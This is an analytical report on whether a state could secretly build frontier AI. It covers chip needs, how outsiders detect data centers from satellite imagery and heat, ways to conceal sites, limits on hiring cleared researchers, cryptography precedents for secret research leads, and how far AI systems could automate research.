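Automated research would need far more computing power, because the copies of the AI system would propose experiments much faster than the program could run them. Twenty thousand artificial researchers sharing 10,000 chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the best reason to think that a secret program might produce a decisive cyber tool but not win a race to automate AI research.

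### Whether better algorithms make up for scarce chips

With better algorithms, a program that is too small today might be large enough in a few years. Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given run by a factor of three each year. A run that takes four years on 10,000 H100e today would take a little over five months on the same hardware two years from now.

Chinese companies have partly made up for scarce chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, short of chips and money, had turned to better algorithms and engineering to keep up with American labs. A secret state program could hire people with the same skills.

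But its rivals would benefit as well. If the computing power required falls by a factor of three for everyone, a rival with a hundred times as many chips can still do a hundred times as much. More chips also help a developer find better algorithms, because testing ideas takes computing power and most ideas fail. IFP quotes the chief executive of DeepSeek, the usual example of clever engineering on a small budget, as saying that "money has never been the problem" and that the problem was bans on chip shipments.

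Some algorithmic improvements also work only at large scale. A commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If that is roughly right, a small program could read about the best new methods and still gain little from them.

Another commenter thought researchers would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A third replied that the American and Chinese governments would then be best placed to exploit it in secret, because they would have more compute and knowledge than outsiders, and that each could run many superintelligent systems without the other knowing. Such an algorithm would do more than any smuggling network to make a secret program practical, but nobody has found one, and nothing in the record suggests that one is close.

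Much of the dispute is about whether a decisive system has to reach a fixed level of capability or stay ahead of its rivals. If it only has to break into today's military networks, better algorithms help the secret program by letting it reach that level with fewer chips. But if rivals use their own stronger models to find and repair the flaws it would exploit, the required level rises, and the program with fewer chips falls behind. Automated research depends more clearly on staying ahead, so a hidden program would gain little from progress that its rivals share.

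Whether a secret program could take the lead also depends on what its rivals are doing. If a treaty had shut down most of the world's AI chips, a hidden program with 100,000 chips could move ahead by continuing its work.

A secret program can improve its position slightly by using every method that others publish and sharing none of its own. This works best when other developers publish openly, but the leading American companies now keep most of their best methods to themselves.

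A program that needs fewer chips is also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten compare ways of enforcing limits on AI as the number of chips needed falls. They argue that tracking new chips from the factory still works fairly well because so few companies make them. Finding chips that are already hidden becomes impractical first, since a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are many more buildings to check.

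## Whether the data centers could be found

A state that has obtained 100,000 chips still has to put them in buildings and power them for months. To learn what the state is doing, a rival has to find those buildings, recognize that they hold AI chips, and work out what the chips are computing. Satellite images help most with finding a large site, less with recognizing what it holds, and hardly at all with working out what the chips are computing.

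### What a large data center looks like from above

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center that draws 100 megawatts has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat. Most of the cooling equipment stands outside the building or on its roof. Cooling towers are large blocks topped by fans several feet wide. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many small fans.

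Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts find sites for their public map of AI data centers by looking for cooling equipment together with rows of backup diesel generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse can be just as big, but it usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

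These signs vary from place to place. Substations in China often sit inside plain rectangular buildings, some chillers are indoors, and the power plant may be miles away.

Construction is easier to follow than operation because it changes a large area of land over 18 to 30 months. The FAS guide tracks a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and builders were still putting up the steel in August.

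Images can therefore show that a developer's claim is false. But Khazna had announced the project in October 2024, so the analyst knew which site to watch. An image from the previous May shows two fenced construction yards near a housing development, and nothing in it points to a data center.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment. Epoch uses this formula, in which IT power means the power that goes to the computers themselves:

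IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW based on these figures. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Epoch thinks about 80% of its estimates of data centers' power use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates depend on identifying the type of cooling correctly. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

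Epoch estimates a data center's computing capacity from its power, usually by inferring the type of chip from the owner's purchases. Analysts might not know who owns a secret site or what the owner has bought, so their estimate of its computing capacity would be much rougher.

### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what data centers of several sizes would look like if nobody tried to hide them. The table gives their main points, with approximate power figures.

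| Size in H100e | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Heavy industry and large cryptocurrency mines | Very probably |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smaller factories, mines and university campuses | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | With difficulty |
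| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | Not by its appearance |

A data center with 10,000 H100e would have cooling that looks too big for its building. The chips would fit into about 2,000 square meters, but in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A data center with 1,000 H100e would have no cooling towers, because they are not economical below 5 to 10 MW. One with 100 H100e would fit entirely in a 12-meter container.

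Power use is also a limited clue. A data center draws nearly the same amount day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings drops after hours, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, which is few enough to check one by one, but the estimate probably leaves out many Chinese sites. Analysts would also need the utility's records, which a state running a secret program would not hand over.

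#### The evidence for the 10 MW threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of about 10,000 H100e (10 MW) or more if nobody was hiding them. This figure rests mainly on a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

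The sample therefore included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real detection threshold could be anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that they relied on a single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, they write, but not that smaller sites would escape detection, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

A perfect record on real data centers also doesn't show how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers. If a country had 200,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 2,000 buildings before they could be confident they had found a secret data center.

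FAS is more pessimistic about searching without a lead. Its guide deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that even these may look too generic for analysts to identify unless they already know the location. It describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present." Clymer's result is compatible with this if, as seems likely, recognizing a data center in a chosen image is much easier than searching a whole country for one.

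The rule about cooling has at least one known exception. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, which probably draw more than 10 MW in total. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as developers pack more power into each building, but a state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency could keep using it.

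The threshold will also allow more computing power over time, because it depends on heat rather than on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. For late 2028 it projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW, or about 2,300 per megawatt. A 10 MW site with the late-2028 mix of chips would hold about 23,000 H100e.

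#### If the state is trying to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state actively conceals them. They think the upper end would be difficult to achieve, and say researchers have barely studied what a determined state could do.

The lower end of this range is enough to run the cyber tool described earlier, but even the upper end is far less than companies have today. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading data centers had about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024. The largest now has eleven times as many.

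Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that a hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips, the number they think would remain after researchers traced the rest to an owner. This limit does not cover chips held by a front, such as an apparently ordinary cloud company that uses them for secret work, because those chips have a known owner.

### How much of the world's computing outsiders have located

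Epoch AI's map covers 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The smallest draw under 50 MW, and the largest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW.

In November 2025, Epoch's map of data centers covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch is a small nonprofit working from commercial satellite images and public documents, so a large intelligence agency could very likely find a larger share.

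Epoch finds most of its sites through news stories, company announcements, social media and other databases, and only then studies the images. In one case, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Analysts also use the air quality permits that American developers need for their backup generators. The applications often list the number of generators and may include blueprints. A secret program would leave analysts far less evidence, because it would announce nothing and file no public permits, and it could avoid the designs they already recognize.

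Not all of the missing 54% is hidden or hard to find. Epoch has concentrated on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and is still expanding its coverage abroad. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

The AI Futures Project's estimate is much higher, with inspectors finding all but 1.5% of chips. That estimate depends partly on customer records, which the inspectors would use to trace chips outside giant data centers, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Rivals without an agreement would have to buy or steal those records.

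### Ways to hide a site

#### Generating power off the grid

A state can keep a data center out of utility records by giving it its own power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be fairly simple at any scale. However, the plant itself is visible, so this only partly hides the data center.

Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints. A secret site in a country without a free press would not face complaints, but a foreign satellite could count its turbines just as easily.

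A data center that generates its own power off-grid still gives off heat. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 meters that showed heat from the cooling systems and substations of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. If such images work as well as the company claims, they could show whether a finished building is in use, which ordinary photographs rarely do. However, the Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and its heat alone would not distinguish it from an AI data center.

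#### Going underground

Burying the computers hides the building but not the heat, which still has to come to the surface as hot air or water. Power also has to get in. Digging also produces a lot of rock, which trucks have to carry away.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) mentions mines and excavated caverns as easier places to hide data centers than the seabed, because technicians could still reach the machines. A state could explain much of the activity at such a site as mining.

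Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors. But they have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion rather than for searching a country. The operators could also dampen the vibrations.

#### Looking like something else

Teague and colleagues think it would be easier still to put the data center in an ordinary industrial building. Chips could arrive in normal shipments, and nobody would wonder why people went to work there.

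The best cover would be a factory that already needs a lot of power and cooling. An aluminum smelter draws a steady load day and night, so adding a 50 MW data center to one that uses 500 MW would raise its demand by only a tenth. A steelworks would hide the heat well, but if it melted scrap in electric furnaces, its power use would fluctuate sharply, and a constant extra load might show in detailed records. The plant would be most convincing if it really made its stated product, as Biopreparat's drug factories did.

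A state could also hide one AI data center among many others. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counted more than 250 that Chinese organizations had built or announced by mid-2024. A foreign analyst who found one more would have little reason to suspect it. Hiding a data center this way is much cheaper than digging a cavern, and it works for data centers too large to plausibly hide underground.

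#### Underwater

Seawater cools computers very well, and satellites cannot photograph a data center on the seabed 35 meters down. Microsoft kept 864 servers at that depth, in a steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule used only 240 kilowatts and held no AI chips.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model underwater on 100,000 H100e. The chips and their supporting equipment would need 150 to 200 MW. This would require 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed, if each capsule used 2 MW. No independently verified capsule has used that much. Power cables and cooling would be manageable.

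Repairs would be the worst problem for an underwater data center. While Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the fault by cleaning a fiber-optic cable or plugging a part back in. Underwater, the program would need many spare chips and connections, or have to keep raising capsules.

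If the program did get the site running, it would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues calculated how fast the water would have to move past the capsules to keep the surface from warming by more than 0.3°C, which is within normal variation. They assumed 200 MW of heat spread across a strip 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep:

minimum current = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × temperature rise × width × depth)

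This comes to about 0.17 meters a second, and most open coasts have faster currents. The electrical equipment would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, the same frequencies as ships and wind farms. A sensor would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the hum, which usually means inside the state's own waters.

Rivals would have a better chance of finding the site during construction. Only 20 to 30 ships can lay suitable power cables, and few shipyards can build the capsules. Satellites can watch the ships and the shipyards, and later repairs would bring ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could keep the site secret if it cared about secrecy more than cost and speed, but that using a disguised factory or a mine would be much easier.

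#### Spreading the work over many sites

A program could also spread 100,000 H100e across 100 sites, with 1,000 at each. Each site would draw about 1 MW and look like a hospital or a large supermarket from above.

Splitting the training of one model across separate sites is difficult because the chips have to keep sharing their results. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, a full set of updates is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 11 minutes, while chips in a single building exchange updates every few seconds.

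Better methods reduce this problem. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described work at Google DeepMind that let training across distant sites use about one-hundredth of the bandwidth. In the example above, that would cut the wait to six or seven seconds.

Even with a hundredfold saving in bandwidth, distributed training can still be slower than training in one building, because sites have to wait for one another and cope with broken connections, and may use their chips less efficiently. The largest successful distributed run was about 0.1% of frontier scale, so any figure for the delay at full scale is a guess. If a distributed program got half as much useful work from each chip, a run that takes five months in one building would take ten.

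Splitting up the program also creates new ways to find it. Traffic between chips normally stays inside the building, where a foreign agency cannot easily measure it. In a split program, it would travel over long-distance lines, and an observer could see its volume and timing even if it were encrypted. The state could lay private cables but would have to hide those too. Every site would also need guards, technicians and deliveries. If each site had a 2% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance that rivals would discover at least one would be about 87%.

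MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. But that paper is about a worldwide pause, when an undeclared room full of AI chips would be evidence of a crime. Today such a room is legal, and the world has at least 10,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. A rival that found one of the hundred sites might have no reason to look for the others.

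Running a finished model across many sites is much easier than training one that way, because separate copies can work without exchanging updates. A state could train a model at one large site that rivals know about, then move the weights to small, secret sites.

### Beijing's new military complex

A site's purpose can stay secret even when the site is in plain view. China is building a military complex in southwest Beijing that covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon. According to Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, the Financial Times reported on the complex, including signs of underground construction.

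Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, writes that the complex is probably the hardened command center it appears to be. But he suggests that it could also hide an enormous data center for training AGI. The site has plenty of room, and its military purpose explains the guards. One large campus would avoid the delays of training across several sites. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat.

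Webster looked for signs of large-scale AI computing in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, and reports that there is no public evidence of any. He adds that a state with a covert program would try to conceal the signs, but that is equally true of any other large, well-guarded site. His argument shows that the complex would be a good place for a secret data center, which is very weak evidence that it contains one.

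The lake might make the heat easier to find. Teague and colleagues calculated that an underwater cluster releasing 150 MW into calm fresh water could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, and by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. A shallow lake could warm more. Cooling towers could release most of the heat instead, but they would be visible.

Analysts could improve on Webster's guess by watching for new substations, heavy power lines and cooling equipment that a command center would not need. If they found 300 MW of cooling at the site, they would have good reason to suspect a data center. They still could not tell whether it was training a frontier model, processing satellite images or running simulations of nuclear weapons.

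### What runs inside

Even in the United States, researchers often cannot tell who is using a data center. Epoch has counted the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site and estimated its chips, power and cost, but still lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)." AI companies rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret arrangements, so the owner of the chips may not be the company training models on them.

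An observer could learn little about a single site from its outside network traffic, because the pattern that distinguishes a large training run is in the traffic between the chips, which stays inside the building. Downloads and backups do cross the outside network, but a secret program could disconnect the site and carry data in on disks.

Inspectors with access to the site could learn much more. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system of permanent inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and tests in which inspectors rerun a declared computation to check that it gives the same result. All of this requires the state's consent. A rival without that consent would have to rely on hacking or on someone who works at the site.

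## What secrecy costs in researchers and ideas

A state that hides a data center also needs people who can train a frontier model in it. Fewer researchers can or will join a secret program, and those who do get no public credit. Compartmentation stops them from helping one another, and nobody outside can point out their mistakes. The smaller pool of researchers would hurt an American program much more than a Chinese one.

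### A smaller pool of researchers

#### Pay and willingness

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of $1 million a year for most researchers at the leading labs and over $30 million for a few stars. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at about $200,000, and a secret program has no shares to offer.

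Pay is still probably the easiest problem to solve. Paying 500 researchers $1.5 million each would cost $750 million a year, about a tenth of the price of the hardware in xAI's Colossus. A state could get around its own pay scale by hiring through a contractor or a front company.

Some researchers would refuse to work on a secret state AI program, whatever the salary. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse. Google has since agreed to supply models for classified systems, so such objections evidently have less influence than they did. Recruiting is harder still for a covert program, because it cannot tell candidates what the job is until they have passed its security checks.

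#### Citizenship

Most leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Of those working at American institutions, only 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned it in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe.

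Small elite teams can be even more international. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers who were joining. All were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

These figures overstate what a citizens-only program would lose, because many people who arrived as students have probably become citizens. Of the 100 researchers in the sample who had studied in China and were working in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there six years later. A naturalized citizen can get a security clearance, though having close relatives in China makes it harder.

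In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all of them. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, which was too short a time to show how a permanent nationality rule would affect research.

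Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues for matching the checks to the job instead. Most employees would need only a basic screening, while the few who could copy a model's weights would face a deep investigation. This would work fairly well for a company, but in a covert program even a junior researcher would know the program exists, so nearly everyone would need the deep investigation.

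In January 2026, 11 US senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, partly because of the Genesis Mission, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. About 3,200 Chinese citizens had received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year.

#### Clearances

A new worker at an American defense contractor now waits an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, ClearanceJobs reports. That includes 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the final decision. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, in Homeland Security Newswire, cites an older average of 206 days. That average covers only the fastest 90% of cases, so the two numbers don't show that waits have grown.

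Researchers could stay at their companies while they waited, which would keep their knowledge current. But other employers would have eight months to make them a better offer.

A government can also let people start work before their vetting is finished. About 80% of workers who go through federal vetting can start before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). That figure covers many ordinary government jobs, and only about half of agencies supplied data, so the share in highly secret programs could be much lower. But in January 2025, President Trump authorized temporary access to top secret material for some incoming officials. He could do the same for AI researchers if he accepted a greater risk of hiring a spy.

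#### China's own researchers

A Chinese program could hire only Chinese citizens and lose far fewer researchers. The Hoover Institution examined the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. Of the 271 whose employers and universities it could trace, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. At NeurIPS in 2025, half of the researchers presenting work had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

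Experience abroad still seems to matter for top people in Chinese AI. Only 10 of the 31 people in DeepSeek's core team are known to have spent their whole careers in China. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot, earned his doctorate in the United States.

China has begun to restrict such people's travel. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report in May 2026 that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. By September, some of them also needed approval for trips by their spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and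 neither gives the number of people covered.

That same month, China publicly adopted exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

The limits apply to people at well-known companies, so they are weak evidence of a covert program. But they show that China can restrict leading researchers without first moving them into classified jobs. Over time the rules could shrink the pool of talent, because engineers who want an international career may leave before they become important enough for the list.

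### No public credit

Researchers in a secret program can't show their work to future employers, whereas DeepSeek's researchers can because the company publishes. In one year, its authors' median citation count rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers cited its 2025 papers so quickly. Secrecy would probably make it hardest to recruit young researchers, who have not yet established a reputation.

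The leading American companies also limit what their staff publish, and they have recruited well by paying more. A state can offer some recognition inside the program, too. The NSA, for instance, has had a classified technical journal since the 1950s, where its mathematicians can earn the respect of their colleagues.

### Colleagues who cannot help one another

If a program divides 500 researchers into ten sealed teams of 50, the number of pairs who can compare notes falls from 124,750 (500 × 499 ÷ 2) to 12,250 (10 × 50 × 49 ÷ 2), about a tenth as many. The real loss is smaller because most of the separated pairs would have had little to discuss, but nobody can tell in advance which conversation would have kept a training run from failing.

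Much of the skill in AI is learned through experience and hard to write down, as it was in Soviet biology. For example, an engineer who has seen a large training run fail may recognize the same fault in a colleague's results.

OpenAI has adopted a mild form of compartmentation, which it calls "information tenting." It limits which employees can see sensitive work, such as new algorithms, and where they can talk about it, according to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. OpenAI is still one of the leading developers more than a year later, so some compartmentation evidently does not ruin AI research. A covert program would need much more of it, since OpenAI does not have to hide that it trains models.

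### No outside criticism

Talented people working in secret can miss simple mistakes. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA had designed to let the authorities unlock users' calls. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested the system and found that this access depended on a check value of only 16 bits. That allows 65,536 possibilities, so a user could generate fake values until one passed, then encrypt calls that the authorities couldn't unlock.

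AI researchers can catch some of their own errors, because a bad training method usually produces a worse model. They are less likely to notice a flaw in the test they use to measure the model. A secret program could set up a separate team to look for errors in its work, but its members would need clearances and would probably have learned the same methods as the people they were checking.

### Two secret leads in cryptography

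Cryptography, the study of codes, is a useful test of whether secret science falls behind, because two organizations later revealed what they had known. One case involved GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the other IBM and the NSA.

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead | Known use during the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | None |
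| A practical method based on prime numbers | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | None |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years | Strengthening an American cipher |

#### Public-key encryption

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle, because the receiver could give everyone a key for encrypting messages and keep a different one for decrypting them. But he could not find a practical way to do it.

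Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, joined GCHQ in 1973, heard about the problem and reportedly solved it in about half an hour. In his method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product, N. The sender encrypts a message, written as a number m, like this:

encrypted message = the remainder when mᴺ is divided by N

Anyone who knows the two primes can reverse this easily, but anyone else would have to work them out from N, which is extremely hard when the primes are large. Soon afterward his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

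Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published that second method in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed a method very similar to Cocks's. GCHQ had done nothing with its discoveries, largely because the computers of the time were too slow to make them practical. It made them public only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then companies were using the public versions to protect credit card payments on the internet.

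GCHQ therefore made the discovery first but fell behind in using it. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and nothing in the papers GCHQ released suggests it had thought of them. GCHQ probably also lost time because so few people worked on the problem. Ellis's question went unanswered for more than three years, until a newcomer happened to hear it.

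#### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM and the NSA kept a longer lead and used it. In the mid-1970s, with advice from the NSA, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. An attacker using this technique encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how the results differ.

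The designers made DES resistant to differential cryptanalysis and, after talks with the NSA, did not explain why. They feared that publishing their reasons would cost the United States an advantage over other countries. The design was public, but outsiders studied it for about 15 years without working out what the designers had protected it against, and some suspected a hidden weakness.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990. Their best attack on the full version of DES needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, so it was barely practical. But they broke several other ciphers much more easily, including one that a Japanese telephone company had introduced in 1987. Secrecy had therefore left other designers' ciphers vulnerable. It is not publicly known whether the NSA also used the technique to read foreign messages.

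Outsiders eventually caught up. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that worked somewhat better against DES. The designers either did not know about it or chose not to guard against it.

#### What the cases suggest about AI

A state would probably struggle to keep an AI method secret for 16 years. In 1974, hardly anyone outside government and a few companies studied ciphers, but many thousands of people now look for better ways to train AI. Developing new ideas in cryptography also took little more than paper, while an AI program without enough chips would have trouble testing its ideas.

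Still, the program might not need 16 years. A two-year lead, the shortest in the table, would be plenty if the last few months decide the race. GCHQ could not use what it had found, but an AI program with enough chips could start using a better training method almost at once.

The two cases also leave out any secrets that never came out, so the longest leads may be missing from the record.

### Taking from open research and giving nothing back

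1. Companies and universities publish papers, and some companies publish the weights of their models.
2. A secret program can read the papers, adapt the models and hire people who worked on them.
3. Outsiders learn nothing from the program in return.
4. So it can keep up with the public field and stay ahead wherever its own researchers make a discovery.

The best reason to doubt that isolation must make a program fall behind is that a few hundred researchers working in secret can still use what the rest of the world has published. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American startups already build on Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. A secret program could also build on these models without telling anyone.

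A secret program gains less from public research when companies stop publishing. OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them. If so, a program that relies on public research will always be months behind.

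The delay means a secret program needs more chips to get the same results. Assume again that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. A program using methods a year out of date would then need three times as many chips as a company using current methods, so its 100,000 hidden chips would do the work of about 33,000.

Hiring can fill part of the gap. A researcher who leaves a leading lab remembers what worked and, often just as usefully, what failed. But companies compete fiercely for the same people, and Wilkins mentions reports that Meta offered some OpenAI staff nine-figure signing bonuses. Because of information tenting, each recruit may also know only part of the method. Their knowledge also goes out of date, so the program would have to keep hiring.

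Borrowing can therefore keep a state close behind the leaders, but it is a poor way to take the lead. Staying close may be enough for a state that wants only a good cyber tool. China is also better placed than most to borrow, because its companies still publish a great deal and the state can ask them privately for the rest.

### Whether AI systems could replace the staff

AI systems that do research could, in principle, solve much of the staffing problem, because they need no citizenship, security clearance or public credit. Copies of one model can also share everything they learn with each other without telling anyone outside the project.

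The laboratories report rapid progress. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It had said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The companies reported these results themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

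Other results are less impressive. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since.

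Writing more code does not bring an equal gain in finished work either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Even if Claude needed no supervision for the 26% of work it leads, a program of 500 people would still need 370. If that share reached 95%, the program would need only 25. Automation therefore does little to keep a program secret until it covers nearly all the work. The remaining work, such as choosing which questions to pursue and judging whether a result is right, also seems likely to be the hardest to automate.

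A program without outside critics would find it especially hard to automate that judgment. Thousands of copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so having them check one another adds less than a second opinion from people trained elsewhere. Automating research might also solve a secret program's staffing problem but still leave the program further behind, because automated research favors whoever has the most chips.

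## What a program loses without users or customers

Even with enough researchers, a secret program would have no outsiders using its models. A company that releases a model gets conversations to learn from, reports of failures, tests by people it doesn't employ, and money for the next model. A state could replace most of the conversations fairly easily, but it would have more trouble replacing outside criticism. The lost revenue would matter much more to a large program than to a small one.

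### What users' conversations teach a model

When a chatbot gets something wrong, users often complain or rephrase the request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted the follow-up messages in real conversations and found that after the fifth turn, 83% were new attempts that included some feedback. Developers could train on these messages, but researchers disagree about how much that helps.

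Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tried one method on small open models. They showed the model the user's follow-up and measured how it changed the probability of each token in the original answer:

training signal = log (probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

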